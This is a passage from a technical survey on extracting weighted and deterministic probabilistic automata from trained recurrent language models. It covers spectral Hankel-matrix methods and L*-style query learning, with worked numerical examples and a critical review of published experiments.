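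4. Read off the automaton: α = h_row · S⁺, A_σ = P⁺ · H_σ · S⁺, β = P⁺ · h_col. Here h_row is the row of the empty prefix, h_col is the column of the empty suffix, and ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse, which stands in for the inverse when a matrix is not square.

The formula for A_σ follows from the cut used in the proof. If each row of P is α · A_u and each column of S is A_v · β, then H_σ = P · A_σ · S, and the pseudo-inverses cancel P and S. The result is exact if the block has the same rank as the infinite matrix (a "complete" basis) and r equals that rank. Any other factorization of PS into a matrix with r columns and a matrix with r rows gives the same string values, because it only changes the coordinates of the automaton's state.

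Computing next-symbol predictions requires one more vector, β̃ = (I − Σ_σ A_σ)⁻¹ · β, which adds up the values of all continuations. The probability that a string begins with u is α · A_u · β̃, and dividing α · A_u · A_σ · β̃ by this probability gives p(σ | u). The formula for β̃ is valid only if the sum over all strings converges.

### The two-state example at full rank

With prefixes and suffixes {empty, a}, the three blocks for the two-state example contain 12 entries but only eight different strings.

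| Prefix, suffix | H | H_a | H_b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| empty, empty | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| empty, a | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| a, empty | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| a, a | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.008 |

H has singular values of about 0.329 and 0.109, so its rank is 2. The simplest factorization is P = H and S = I, the identity matrix. It gives α = (0.2, 0.2) and β = (1, 0), and each A_σ is H⁻¹ · H_σ:

- A_a has rows (0, 0.1) and (1, 0).
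- A_b has rows (0.411, 0.011) and (−0.111, 0.289).

These vectors and matrices give every string the right probability, even though they do not look like the original automaton and A_b has a negative entry. For example, α · A_a · A_b · β = 0.08, which is the probability of ab. In these coordinates, the automaton's state after a prefix u is the pair (f(u), f(ua)). The matrix A_a encodes f(uaa) = 0.1 · f(u), which holds because two a's lead back to the same state and have joint probability 0.5 × 0.2. The first column of A_b encodes f(ub) = 0.411 · f(u) − 0.111 · f(ua), which holds in both q0 and q1. So eight queries determine the probabilities of all strings, but the states no longer correspond to even and odd numbers of a's. Finding the parity rule would require looking for better coordinates.

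### Values that are no longer probabilities

Problems arise when r is smaller than the true rank. For example, keeping only the singular value 0.329 gives a one-state automaton with initial weight 0.277, final weight 0.840, and loops of weight 0.502 on a and 0.329 on b.

| String | True probability | Rank 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| empty | 0.2 | 0.232 |
| a | 0.2 | 0.116 |
| b | 0.06 | 0.077 |
| aa | 0.02 | 0.058 |
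| ab | 0.08 | 0.038 |
| all strings | 1 | 1.37 |

The values over all strings sum to 0.232 / (1 − 0.502 − 0.329) ≈ 1.37. With these loops, they would sum to 1 only if the empty string had probability 0.169. The procedure does not enforce this, because it takes the value of the empty string from H and the loops from the shifted blocks, and no step involves the sum over all strings.

The repair is easy here because all the weights are positive. Dividing the initial weight by the total gives a one-state PFA that emits a with probability 0.502, emits b with probability 0.329 and stops with probability 0.169. Its KL divergence from the two-state example is 0.38 nats per string, about twice the 0.183 of the best one-state automaton. The decomposition minimized squared error on four table entries, not KL divergence, and normalizing afterwards does not correct for this.

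Negative values are harder to repair. They do not occur at rank 1, because a table of probabilities has leading singular vectors without negative entries, but they can occur at any higher rank. Suppose a network agrees with the two-state example on seven of the eight strings but gives aaa probability 0.021 instead of 0.02. The method then returns a two-state WFA that reproduces all eight probabilities exactly. Its matrix A_a has rows (0, 0.1056) and (1, −0.0056), and it gives the string of 40 a's a value of about −10⁻²². The string's probability in the two-state example is 2 × 10⁻²¹, so the absolute error is tiny, but the negative value means that the WFA does not define a distribution.

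Ayache and colleagues replace every negative value with 10⁻³⁰ when they compute perplexity. On one of their data sets, more than 40% of the test strings needed this at high ranks, yet the perplexity stayed near the network's own. They infer that the affected strings are very improbable under the network, so that zero is a good approximation. This argument is weaker than it looks, because their formula weights each test string by its probability under the network, so a rare string has little effect whatever value it gets. In an ordinary KL estimate, where every sampled string counts equally, the replacement would raise the estimate substantially. If a tenth of the samples had a true log-probability of about −20 and were assigned 10⁻³⁰, whose natural log is about −69, the estimate would rise by about 5 nats per string.

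The replacement also leaves a total that is not 1. One could instead set negative next-symbol scores to zero after each prefix and rescale the rest to sum to 1. This gives proper next-symbol distributions wherever some score is positive, but the rescaled model is in general no longer a WFA, so it does not allow the exact calculations that motivated the extraction. Requiring non-negative weights from the start would avoid the problem, since any such automaton with a finite total can be converted into a PFA. However, singular value decomposition would then no longer solve the fitting problem, and some WFAs have no equivalent PFA.

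### Choosing the basis and the rank

A basis can miss a state. With prefixes and suffixes {empty, b}, the block for the two-state example has rows (0.2, 0.06) and (0.06, 0.018). The second row is 0.3 times the first, because b never leaves q0, so the block has rank 1 and there appears to be nothing to truncate. The resulting one-state automaton has a loop of weight 1.03 on a, so its values for a, aa, aaa and so on grow without limit, and their sum is infinite. One cannot check directly that a basis is complete, since that requires the rank of the infinite matrix, but it is some evidence of completeness if the rank stops growing as one adds strings.

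Ayache and Eyraud build the basis by sampling strings and adding each string's prefixes to one set and its suffixes to the other. The strings can be drawn uniformly at random or sampled from the network. Uniform sampling works for any black box, but an alphabet of 20 symbols has about 10¹³ strings of length 10, so on average each has a probability of at most 10⁻¹³. The row of such a string is practically zero and carries almost no information. Strings sampled from the network give rows with larger entries.

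A table with p prefixes, s suffixes and k symbols has p · s · (k + 1) entries, counting the shifted blocks. With 3,000 prefixes, 3,000 suffixes and 20 symbols, that is 189 million entries, and a pretrained transformer's vocabulary is thousands of times larger than this 20-symbol alphabet.

A low rank r discards structure, as in the 1.37 example, but a high rank keeps directions with tiny singular values. The formulas for A_σ and β divide by those values, which exaggerates whatever in the table a small automaton cannot match. In practice, people try many ranks, which takes little extra computation because every rank uses the same table and decomposition.

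### The 2018 experiments

Ayache and colleagues tested the method on 48 synthetic data sets and two real ones. The synthetic sets came from PAutomaC, a competition in learning distributions over strings. Its organisers had generated them from random PDFAs, PFAs and HMMs with 6 to 73 states and 4 to 23 symbols. One real set contained English verbs spelled with 33 symbols, and the other contained sensor readings of fuel consumption in trucks, reduced to 18 symbols. For each set, they trained a recurrent network with two layers of gated recurrent units (GRUs), then used uniformly random bases to extract automata of ranks 1 to 100. They describe bases of 300 to 800 prefixes and as many suffixes, although their detailed results list 800 to 1,400.

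The automata's perplexity was very close to the networks' on all but two of the synthetic problems, and a small number of states was often enough. On a problem generated by a 69-state PFA, an 11-state WFA matched the network's perplexity on the competition's test strings. On another, a five-state WFA had a perplexity ratio of 0.998 and an NDCG of 0.998 over the top five symbols.

The NDCG scores vary more. The detailed results cover 47 of the 48 synthetic problems. On the test strings, NDCG is above 0.9 for 28 problems and below 0.8 for 12, with a low of 0.44. For comparison, the one-state automaton that ignores parity had an NDCG of 0.86 on the two-state, two-symbol example.

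Negative values are a good warning sign of a low NDCG. In all 12 problems with an NDCG below 0.8, the automaton with the best perplexity gave negative values to at least 23% of the test strings. Only two of the other 35 problems reached that share. Ayache and colleagues cite problems 11, 21 and 34 as evidence that extraction also works on poorly trained networks, because their perplexity ratios are close to 1. But in all three, 36% to 41% of the test strings had negative values, and the best NDCG was between 0.54 and 0.61. The perplexity ratio depends mostly on a few probable strings, so it can be close to 1 even when the predictions after most prefixes are poor.

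### The 2021 experiments

Eyraud and Ayache repeated the study on a larger scale, with the 48 PAutomaC problems and 14 of the 15 SPiCe problems, which include natural language, software and biological sequences. They left out the other SPiCe problem because it has 6,722 symbols. The networks had two recurrent layers of 400 units, the bases ranged from 100 to 3,000 prefixes and suffixes, and the ranks went up to the full size of the table.

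Sampling the basis from the network was clearly better than sampling it uniformly. On strings from the network, the average WER-D (the share of prefixes after which the automaton and the network disagree on the most likely next symbol) fell from 0.336 to 0.259 over the PAutomaC problems, and the average NDCG rose from 0.848 to 0.915. Larger bases also helped. All but one of the SPiCe problems had their best scores with the largest basis the server could handle, which suggests that still larger ones would do better. With 3,000 prefixes and suffixes, the extraction finished on only three of the 14 SPiCe problems.

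| Best scores on strings from the network | PAutomaC (48) | SPiCe (14) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average WER-D | 0.26 | 0.67 |
| Average NDCG, top five symbols | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| Problems with WER-D below 0.2 | 21 | 0 |

The gap between the two columns matters most for applying the method to real data. On 13 of the 14 SPiCe problems, the best automaton's most likely next symbol differed from the network's more than half the time. These scores are slightly inflated because the best setting for each problem and measure was chosen on the same strings used for testing.

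As a baseline, Eyraud and Ayache trained an n-gram model on strings sampled from each network, using 10 million symbols per problem. They judge the WFAs slightly better on most of the PAutomaC problems. Their detailed results support this for NDCG, where the WFA scores better on 28 of 48 problems, but on WER-D the n-gram model scores better on 25. On SPiCe the n-gram model did clearly better overall, especially with large alphabets. PAutomaC problems 11, 21 and 34 remained difficult for the WFA, which had NDCG scores of 0.48 to 0.64 against 0.84 to 0.89 for the n-gram model. Eyraud and Ayache suspect that the bases are incomplete on such problems, where the alphabet and the source automaton are both large.

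The best rank averaged about 175. A WFA of that rank over 20 symbols has about 613,000 weights, compared with 2 million parameters in the recurrent part of the network alone.

On most problems, the singular values fall steeply and then level off at very small values, often after the first 10 to 30. Eyraud and Ayache call the position of this bend the "Hankel rank" and argue from this pattern that the trained networks compute something close to a finite-state distribution, even on data that no automaton generated. They found the same with LSTMs, which in theory can compute more than GRUs.

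The evidence for this is mixed. If a prefix begins only one string in a million, no entry in its row exceeds 10⁻⁶. The row then barely affects the singular values, even if the network's predictions after that prefix follow a pattern that the automaton lacks. Cutting at the bend also worsens the scores. Compared with the best scores, the median loss in WER-D at the Hankel rank was about 0.12 on the 48 PAutomaC problems, and the loss was more than 0.2 on 13 of them, though Eyraud and Ayache describe the scores at that rank as close to the best.

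### Weighted automata as linear recurrent networks

A WFA is a simple kind of recurrent network. Its state after a prefix u is the vector α · A_u, and reading a symbol σ multiplies this vector by A_σ. Rabusseau, Li and Precup make the connection exact in *Connecting Weighted Automata and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning* (2018).

An ordinary recurrent network updates its hidden vector by h_t = g(W · x_t + U · h_{t−1} + b), where x_t encodes the current symbol and g is the activation function. The network adds the contributions of the symbol and the previous state. A second-order network instead multiplies them, so h_t = g(T · x_t · h_{t−1}), where T is a three-dimensional array of weights. Since x_t has a 1 in the position of the current symbol and zeros elsewhere, multiplying T by x_t selects one slice of T, which is a matrix. If g leaves its input unchanged, the network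 is linear, and each step multiplies the hidden vector by the current symbol's matrix, as in a WFA. The slices of T are the WFA's matrices A_σ, the first hidden vector is α, and the output layer applies β.

For the two-state example, T has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 entries. The hidden vector starts at (1, 0) and becomes (0, 0.5) after a and (0.1, 0) after aa. The output for aa is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. A linear first-order network could not do this, because each symbol adds the same vector in every state.

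The correspondence preserves size, so the smallest WFA for a function has as many states as the smallest linear second-order network for that function has hidden units. It also lets the spectral algorithm learn these networks, which gives what Rabusseau and colleagues believe is the first learning algorithm for them that converges to the right function as the data grow. A sequel, *Connecting Weighted Automata, Tensor Networks and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning* (2020), extends the correspondence to inputs that are continuous vectors instead of symbols.

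Spectral extraction therefore amounts to replacing a nonlinear network with a linear second-order one. Because GRUs, LSTMs and softmax outputs are all nonlinear, the equivalence does not show how much is lost in the replacement.

### The best automaton of a given size

The singular value decomposition finds the best rank-r approximation to the table, but this need not yield the best automaton with r states, because the truncated table is usually not a Hankel matrix. Lacroce, Panangaden and Rabusseau (2021), in *Extracting Weighted Automata for Approximate Minimization in Language Modelling*, give an example over the single letter a. A string of n a's has probability (8/9) · 3⁻ⁿ if n is even and zero if n is odd. The infinite table has rank 2, with singular values 0.9 and 0.1. Truncating it at rank 1 leaves 8/81 in the row of the empty string and the column of aa, but puts zero in the row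 of a and the column of a. In a Hankel matrix these entries would be equal, since both give the value of aa.

A theorem by Adamyan, Arov and Krein (1971), known as AAK theory, shows that for a one-letter alphabet, requiring the rank-k approximation of H to be a Hankel matrix does not increase the smallest possible error. The error is the spectral norm of the difference between the two matrices, which is the largest factor by which that difference can stretch a vector. No matrix of rank k has an error below the (k+1)-th singular value of H, and exactly one Hankel matrix of rank k attains this minimum. The L2 distance between the functions the two matrices represent is at most this error, because the difference between the functions is the first column of the difference between the matrices.

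In the example, the best one-state WFA is therefore at distance 0.1. It assigns 0.9 to the empty string and zero to every other string. The plain spectral method, applied to the whole table, assigns 8/9 to the empty string and also zero to the rest, at a distance of about 0.105, so the gain is small here. The optimum is not a distribution either, since its values sum to 0.9, and its KL divergence is infinite.

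For a network the Hankel rank may be infinite. Suppose that a network over one letter stops with probability 1/(n + 2) after n letters. A string of n a's then has probability 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)), which falls too slowly for any WFA, since a one-letter WFA with a finite total has values that shrink exponentially. Lacroce and colleagues handle such cases by querying the network on strings up to length n and treating all longer strings as having probability zero. They compute the best k-state WFA for this finite table, after adding a little random noise if two neighbouring singular values might coincide. If σ_k is the smallest error any k-state WFA can achieve, the error of theirs satisfies

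σ_k ≤ error ≤ σ_k + 2 · (1 − f(0) − f(1) − … − f(n)).

The term in brackets is the probability of a string longer than n. In the example with infinite rank, it equals 1/(n + 2), so queries up to length 1,000 bring the error within 0.002 of the optimum. The singular values of the finite table also give σ_k to within the same tail probability, so finitely many queries are enough to compute an upper bound on the distance between the network and the automaton. This is consistent with the undecidability of equivalence, because the bound never shows that the distance is exactly zero. The bound assumes a tight network. For the leaking network whose finite strings have total probability 0.702, the right-hand side would never fall below σ_k + 0.59.

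All of this holds only for one letter, and Lacroce and colleagues report no experiments. The proof relies on Fourier analysis over the integers, which applies because a one-letter string is determined by its length. The argument fails with two letters because order then matters, and ab and ba are different strings. *Towards an AAK Theory Approach to Approximate Minimization in the Multi-Letter Case* (Lacroce, Panangaden and Rabusseau, 2022) restates the problem for larger alphabets using a non-commutative version of the theory. That version guarantees that an optimal approximation exists, but its proof does not show how to construct one, which the paper leaves as an open problem. *Optimal Approximate Minimization of One-Letter Weighted Finite Automata* (2023) still treats the one-letter case.

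## Building a deterministic probabilistic automaton from next-symbol queries

Query learning builds a PDFA state by state from the network's next-symbol distributions. The PDFA's weights are always probabilities, whereas the spectral method can return an automaton with negative values. Every prefix leads to one state, so the states are easier to interpret than those from the spectral method, which rarely correspond to anything a reader would recognise. Most of the methods below are based on L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987 for automata that only accept or reject strings.

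### Angluin's L*

L* uses membership queries, which test whether a given string belongs to the language, and equivalence queries, which return a counterexample if the proposed automaton is wrong.

L* stores the answers to its membership queries in an observation table, with a row for each prefix in a set P and a column for each suffix in a set S. The entry for p and s records whether the language contains ps. If two prefixes have different rows, then for some suffix only one of the two resulting strings is in the language, so the prefixes must lead to different states. L* assigns prefixes with equal rows to the same state until a new suffix gives them different rows.

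L* can build an automaton once the table is closed and consistent. The table is closed if, for every prefix p in P and every symbol σ, some prefix in P has the same row as pσ. If none does, the arrow labelled σ from p's state has no state to point to, and L* adds pσ to P. The table is consistent if any two prefixes in P with equal rows still have equal rows when the same symbol is appended to both. If they don't, L* adds a column that separates the two prefixes.

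For example, L* can learn the language of strings over a and b in which the number of a's is a multiple of three. The table starts with the empty prefix and the empty suffix, whose entry is "yes". The prefix a has the entry "no", which matches no row, so L* adds it. The table is now closed, since aa also has the entry "no" and appending b changes nothing. The resulting automaton has two states and wrongly rejects aaa, so L* adds all prefixes of this counterexample to P. The rows for a and aa are now equal, but appending a gives "no" for a and "yes" for aa. L* therefore adds the suffix a as a column, which makes three different rows and gives the correct automaton.

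Each counterexample leads to at least one more distinct row. The number of distinct rows cannot exceed the number of states in the smallest correct automaton, so L* always stops.

### Conditional probabilities and a tolerance

One can run L* on a language model by using the next-symbol distribution in place of "yes" or "no". Matching rows exactly works for the two-state example, which has only two distributions. But a recurrent network may give a slightly different distribution after every prefix, and exact matching would then make L* add states forever. Weiss and colleagues therefore treat two rows as similar if no entry differs by more than a tolerance t.

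The table's entry for a prefix p and a suffix s is the conditional probability of the last symbol of s, given p and the rest of s. The first columns are the single symbols and the stop symbol, so each row starts out as the next-symbol distribution after p. If the entries were probabilities of whole strings, they would be close to zero for all long prefixes, and those prefixes would count as the same under any fixed tolerance.

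On the two-state example with t = 0.1, the algorithm looks at five prefixes.

| Prefix | a | b | stop | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| empty | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | first state |
| a | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | new state |
| b | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | same as empty |
| aa | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | same as empty |
| ab | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | same as a |

The rows for the empty prefix and for *a* differ by 0.3 in the first column, so they become separate states. The other three rows determine the remaining transitions, and the result is the original automaton.

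With a tolerance above 0.3, the row for a counts as similar to the first row, and the algorithm stops at one state. That state's probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, because P contains only the empty prefix. The equivalence query cannot correct the mistake because it uses the same tolerance. The KL divergence from the two-state example is 0.33 nats per string, compared with 0.183 for the best one-state automaton.

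The two-state example never needs an extra column, because its states already differ in their next-symbol distributions. Weiss and colleagues work through a target that does need one, again with t = 0.1. The symbols a, b and stop have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 both after the empty prefix and after aa. But if an a follows, the probability of another a is 0.7 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. The algorithm therefore adds a column for aa, with entries 0.7 and 0.5, which distinguish the two rows. It stops after two counterexamples with a four-state automaton whose probabilities are not identical to the target's but differ by at most 0.1 after any prefix.

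### Grouping rows into states

Similarity within a tolerance is not transitive. Suppose that a has probability 0.50, 0.58 and 0.66 after three prefixes, that stop has the remaining probability, and that the prefixes are otherwise identical in behavior. With t = 0.1, the 0.58 prefix is similar to both others, but they are not similar to each other. If the algorithm reaches the 0.58 prefix first, it adds no state for the other two, and all three share one state. If it reaches the 0.50 prefix first, it adds the 0.66 prefix as a second state, and the 0.58 prefix could belong to either.

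Once the table is closed and consistent, Weiss and colleagues group its rows into states in four steps.

1. A standard clustering algorithm, DBSCAN, joins rows that are similar to each other or connected by a chain of similar rows.
2. The algorithm splits any cluster from which the same symbol leads to different clusters, since a PDFA allows only one destination.
3. It splits any cluster that contains two dissimilar rows.
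4. It repeats step 2, because step 3 may have created new conflicts.

If the rows for 0.50, 0.58 and 0.66 are all in the table, step 1 puts them in one cluster. The cluster's range is 1.6 times the tolerance, so step 3 splits it in two. The value 0.58 lies exactly in the middle of that range.

Each final cluster becomes a state. Its distribution is the average over its prefixes, weighted by how likely the network is to produce each one. If a transition leads to a prefix that has no row, the algorithm picks a state with a similar row.

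The choice of grouping can change the size of the automaton. *Congruence-Based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* (Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine, 2024) gives an example with three states, in which the symbol *a* has probability 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. With a tolerance of 0.15, the 0.5 state can be grouped with either of the other two. Grouping it with the 0.4 state leaves three states, but grouping it with the 0.6 state leaves two.

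### Rounding or ranking instead of a tolerance

Since 2022, Mayr, Yovine and colleagues have developed versions of L* that replace the tolerance with an equivalence relation, so that two distributions that both match a third always match each other. Carrasco and colleagues discuss several such relations. One divides the range from 0 to 1 into κ equal intervals and treats two distributions as equivalent if each symbol's two probabilities fall in the same interval. Another treats them as equivalent if they rank the top r symbols in the same order, and a third if they have the same top r symbols in any order.

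Two prefixes u and v belong to the same state if, for every string w, the next-symbol distributions after uw and vw are equivalent. This relation is a congruence, meaning an equivalence relation that still holds when the same symbol is appended to both prefixes. It divides the prefixes into classes in exactly one way, and each symbol leads from a given class to exactly one class. The algorithm therefore needs no clustering, and the order in which it compares prefixes does not affect the final automaton.

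If the number of classes is finite and the equivalence queries return correct answers, the algorithm stops with the smallest PDFA equivalent to the network under the chosen relation. Carrasco and colleagues also show that, with rounding, each of the automaton's next-symbol probabilities is within 1/κ of the network's after every prefix, because two probabilities in the same interval differ by at most 1/κ. With the relation that compares only the top symbol, the automaton always makes the same top prediction as the network, but its probabilities may be far from the network's. In practice the equivalence query is a search that may miss a counterexample, so the algorithm may stop with an automaton that doesn't meet these guarantees.

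The drawback of rounding is that it separates close values that lie on either side of a boundary. Weiss and colleagues considered rounding and decided against it for this reason. In the example with 0.50, 0.58 and 0.66, ten intervals put the first two values together, but the probabilities of stop are 0.50, 0.42 and 0.34, which fall in three different intervals. Rounding therefore always gives three states here, while a tolerance of 0.1, which allows the same error, gives one or two. In the two-state example, any κ of 2 or more gives the correct two states.

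Neither approach is sure to find a small automaton when one exists. Carrasco and colleagues describe a model over the single letter a, in which the probability of another a is 0.4 at certain lengths, spaced further and further apart, and 0.6 at all others. A one-state PDFA that always gives 0.5 is within 0.1 of this model everywhere. But no two prefixes with lengths where the probability is 0.4 have similar futures at a tolerance of 0.15, because the next 0.4 comes sooner after one than after the other. An algorithm that groups prefixes by similar futures would therefore need infinitely many states. So would rounding with κ = 7, the smallest value that guarantees an error of at most 0.15. With κ = 3, both 0.4 and 0.6 fall in the middle interval and one state is enough, but the error is only guaranteed to be at most 1/3.

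Carrasco and colleagues conclude that learning with tolerances is not yet well understood. Their paper is purely theoretical, so it does not show how often these problems arise with trained networks.

### Stopping early

The table for a real network may never close, even with a tolerance. Weiss and colleagues therefore let the user limit the running time and the numbers of rows and columns. When the algorithm reaches the column limit, it stops checking consistency but keeps adding rows. When it reaches the row or time limit, it builds a PDFA from the current table. It handles the most probable prefixes first, so it mostly leaves out text that the network rarely produces.

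Two further thresholds, usually 0.01, exclude prefixes that end in a very improbable symbol and suffixes that are very improbable after the prefixes they would separate. A trained network rarely assigns zero probability to a symbol, even one that can never occur at that point in its training data. The network's behaviour after such a symbol may be arbitrary, and without these thresholds the algorithm could spend most of its time adding states to describe that behaviour.

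Whenever the algorithm stops, the PDFA's next-symbol distribution is within the tolerance t of the network's after every prefix in the table. Each counterexample adds at least one prefix to the table. The guarantee does not cover other prefixes, and errors within the tolerance can add up to a large error over a long string.

The lack of transitivity also weakens the bound on the table's size. If similarity were transitive, the number of extra columns would grow at most linearly with the number of rows. With a tolerance, Weiss and colleagues can only show that it grows at most quadratically, since each pair of rows might need its own column.

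### The 2019 experiments

Weiss and colleagues tested the algorithm on 20 two-layer LSTMs with hidden dimensions from 20 to 100. They trained ten on SPiCe problems and seven on probabilistic versions of the Tomita grammars, a standard set of small languages over two symbols. The other three learned small PDFAs that an n-gram model cannot represent, because the current state may depend on symbols arbitrarily far back.

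For comparison, they extracted WFAs with the spectral method of Ayache and colleagues. They also fitted n-gram models (n up to 6) to samples from the networks and ran ALERGIA, a state-merging algorithm, on the same samples. All word error rates (WER) below measure disagreement with the network's top prediction.

The PDFA algorithm recovered the states and transitions of all ten small automata, with probabilities within the tolerance. It took about a minute for each Tomita grammar. The table gives the WER for the other three automata, with each model's size in brackets. Size is the number of contexts for n-gram models and the rank for WFAs.

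| Source | PDFA | Spectral | n-gram | ALERGIA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cycle of nine states | 0 (9) | 0 (80) | 0.129 (63) | 0.004 (56) |
| Cycle of five states | 0 (5) | 0.002 (49) | 0.120 (3,859) | 0.023 (25) |
| Parity of 0s and of 1s | 0 (4) | 0 (44) | 0.189 (63) | 0.020 (47) |

The first two sources move to the next state in the cycle after any symbol. The third is a larger variant of the two-state example. On these sources the spectral method predicts about as well as the PDFA but uses roughly nine to eleven times as many states.

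The SPiCe problems gave a different picture.

| SPiCe problem (symbols) | PDFA | Spectral | n-gram | ALERGIA | PDFA states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (4) | 0.084 | 0.053 | 0.096 | 0.353 | 4,988 |
| 1 (20) | 0.093 | 0.319 | 0.337 | 0.376 | 152 |
| 2 (10) | 0.080 | 0.263 | 0.278 | 0.419 | 962 |
| 3 (10) | 0.327 | 0.466 | 0.460 | 0.679 | 675 |
| 4 (33) | 0.301 | 0.453 | 0.099 | 0.639 | 4,999 |
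| 6 (60) | 0.593 | 0.705 | 0.285 | 0.687 | 5,000 |
| 7 (20) | 0.626 | 0.801 | 0.441 | 0.735 | 4,996 |
| 9 (11) | 0.503 | 0.303 | 0.123 | 0.501 | 4,992 |
| 10 (20) | 0.651 | 0.845 | 0.348 | 0.810 | 4,987 |
| 14 (27) | 0.442 | 0.531 | 0.079 | 0.641 | 4,999 |
| Average WER | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.58 | |
| Average NDCG, top five | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.71 | |

The PDFA did better than the spectral WFA on eight of the ten problems, by both WER and NDCG. But the comparison may overstate the PDFA's advantage. Weiss and colleagues used the 2018 version of spectral extraction, with tables of at most 1,000 prefixes and suffixes, and Eyraud and Ayache later got better results with larger tables and a basis sampled from the network. The PDFA's clearest wins, on problems 1 to 3, also came after Weiss and colleagues adjusted its settings. On problem 1, the standard tolerance of 0.1 gave a single state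 with a WER of 0.376, and the 0.093 in the table required a tolerance of 0.05 and no probability thresholds.

That single state shows how coarse a tolerance of 0.1 can be. Two distributions that give every symbol a probability below 0.1 always count as similar, even if they rank the symbols in opposite orders. Most of the network's probabilities on problem 1 were presumably small, because its loss was 2.77 nats per symbol, not far below the 3.04 of a uniform guess over the 20 symbols and the option to stop. Weiss and colleagues suggest starting with a large tolerance and lowering it if the algorithm accepts an automaton too quickly.

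On seven of the problems the PDFA has almost exactly 5,000 states, the limit on the number of rows, so the algorithm was evidently still finding new states when it stopped. It never passed an equivalence query on a SPiCe problem, except for the one-state automaton.

The n-gram models won clearly on the last six problems, but they used 9 to 37 times as many contexts as the PDFAs had states, and they learned from 5 million sampled strings. Weiss and colleagues attribute the n-gram models' success to the local structure of natural data, where the last few symbols are often enough for a good prediction. The results do not show which method would produce the best compact model of a network trained on such data if all the models were the same size.

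### Inferring the conditionals from string probabilities

Next-symbol probabilities are not always available. Baumgartner and Verwer (2024), in *PDFA Distillation via String Probability Queries*, extract a PDFA from the probabilities of complete strings, which the spectral method also uses. The probability that a string begins with xa is a sum over infinitely many strings, so they approximate it by summing over those already queried.

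The algorithm builds a tree with a node for each queried string. For each arrow, it adds up the probabilities of all queried strings whose path includes that arrow. It sets the stopping probability at the root to P(empty) and divides the remaining probability among the arrows from the root in proportion to their sums. It then works down the tree in the same way.

In the two-state example, the empty string has probability 0.2, a has 0.2 and b has 0.06. After these three queries, the method divides the remaining 0.8 between the arrows a and b in the ratio 0.2 to 0.06. This gives estimates of 0.615 and 0.185, while the correct values are 0.5 and 0.3. With all 127 strings of up to six symbols, the estimates improve to 0.506 and 0.294. Baumgartner and Verwer prove that the estimates converge to the correct values as the tree grows. In a small tree, however, the estimated stopping probability at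 a node can exceed 1 if the estimates on the way to it are too low. Baumgartner and Verwer then either extend the tree or cap the value. If they cap it, the tree no longer reproduces the queried probabilities exactly.

The search for states follows L#, a 2022 relative of L* that works on a tree instead of a table. The root is the first state. The algorithm compares each child of a known state with all known states, and either merges it with one of them or makes it a new state. To test a merge, it replaces the child's stopping probability with the state's and measures how much the probability of the child's string changes. The change must be at most μ for the child and for every node below it that has a counterpart below the state. If several merges pass, it chooses the one with the smallest change. When every arrow from a known state leads to a known state, it tests the automaton on 10,000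 random strings. If the search fails, it makes the tree one level deeper and starts again.

This test has the problem that Weiss and colleagues avoided by using conditional probabilities, because μ limits the error in the probability of a whole string. The two states in the worked example have stopping probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4. With μ = 0.0001, the value used in the experiments, the test cannot distinguish them at a prefix with a probability below 0.0005. With 20 symbols there are 160,000 prefixes of length four, so their average probability is at most about 0.000006. A merge at a prefix with that probability would pass the test whatever the two states predict.

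Baumgartner and Verwer tested the algorithm on ten networks from TAYSIR, a 2023 competition in extracting simple models from trained networks. The alphabets had 7 to 66 symbols, and the trees went down to depth six. The runs took 3 to 106 minutes on a laptop. The resulting PDFAs had 10 to 91 states, compared with 55 to 1,412 for the competition winners, who had also used automata learning. The mean squared error in string probabilities was higher than the winners' on all ten problems, for example 0.0000007 against 0.0000002 on the first.

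Baumgartner and Verwer consider these errors very low, but this measure, like the L2 distance, can be tiny even for a useless automaton. On eight of the ten problems, the root mean squared error is larger than μ, so the errors on some test strings exceeded the bound, which holds only for strings in the tree.

### Exact answers and linear independence

L* can learn a deterministic weighted automaton exactly if the answers to its queries contain no noise. In _An L* Algorithm for Deterministic Weighted Regular Languages_, Pasti, Karagöz and colleagues (2024) fill the table with the values of whole strings and assign two prefixes to the same state if one prefix's row is a constant multiple of the other's.

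In the two-state example, the columns for the empty suffix, a and b give the row (0.2, 0.2, 0.06) for the empty prefix and (0.2, 0.02, 0.08) for a. These are not proportional, so there are two states. The row for b is 0.3 times the first, the row for aa is 0.1 times the first, and the row for ab is 0.4 times the second. The algorithm returns an automaton with initial weight 0.2, final weight 1 in both states, and these arrows:

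| State | a | b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| q0 | 1, go to q1 | 0.3, stay in q0 |
| q1 | 0.1, go to q0 | 0.4, stay in q1 |

The automaton gives every string the correct probability. For example, aa gets 0.2 × 1 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.02. Its weights are not yet those of a PDFA, but rescaling them by the total value from each state, as in Agarwal's proof, restores the original weights. The totals are 5 for q0 and 2.5 for q1, so the weight 1 on the first arrow becomes 1 × 2.5/5 = 0.5. This operation is called weight pushing and goes back to Mehryar Mohri.

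Pasti and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds the smallest such automaton in time proportional to at most N⁵M²k², where N is its number of states, M the length of the longest counterexample and k the number of symbols. The proof assumes that a deterministic automaton exists and that all answers are exact. If the network gave aaa a probability of 0.021 instead of 0.02, the row for aa would no longer be proportional to the first row, and the algorithm would add a state. They acknowledge that one may have to learn a simplified version of a real language model, and they report no experiments.

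Another option is to add a state only if its row is linearly independent of the existing rows. Kaznatcheev and Panangaden (2020), in *Weighted automata are compact and actively learnable*, extend L* this way to weighted automata over any field, including the real numbers. Their algorithm starts with one state and gives each symbol σ a loop of weight f(σ)/f(empty). In the two-state example, the loops have weight 1 on a and 0.3 on b. The one-state automaton gives aa the value 0.2 instead of 0.02, so aa is a counterexample.

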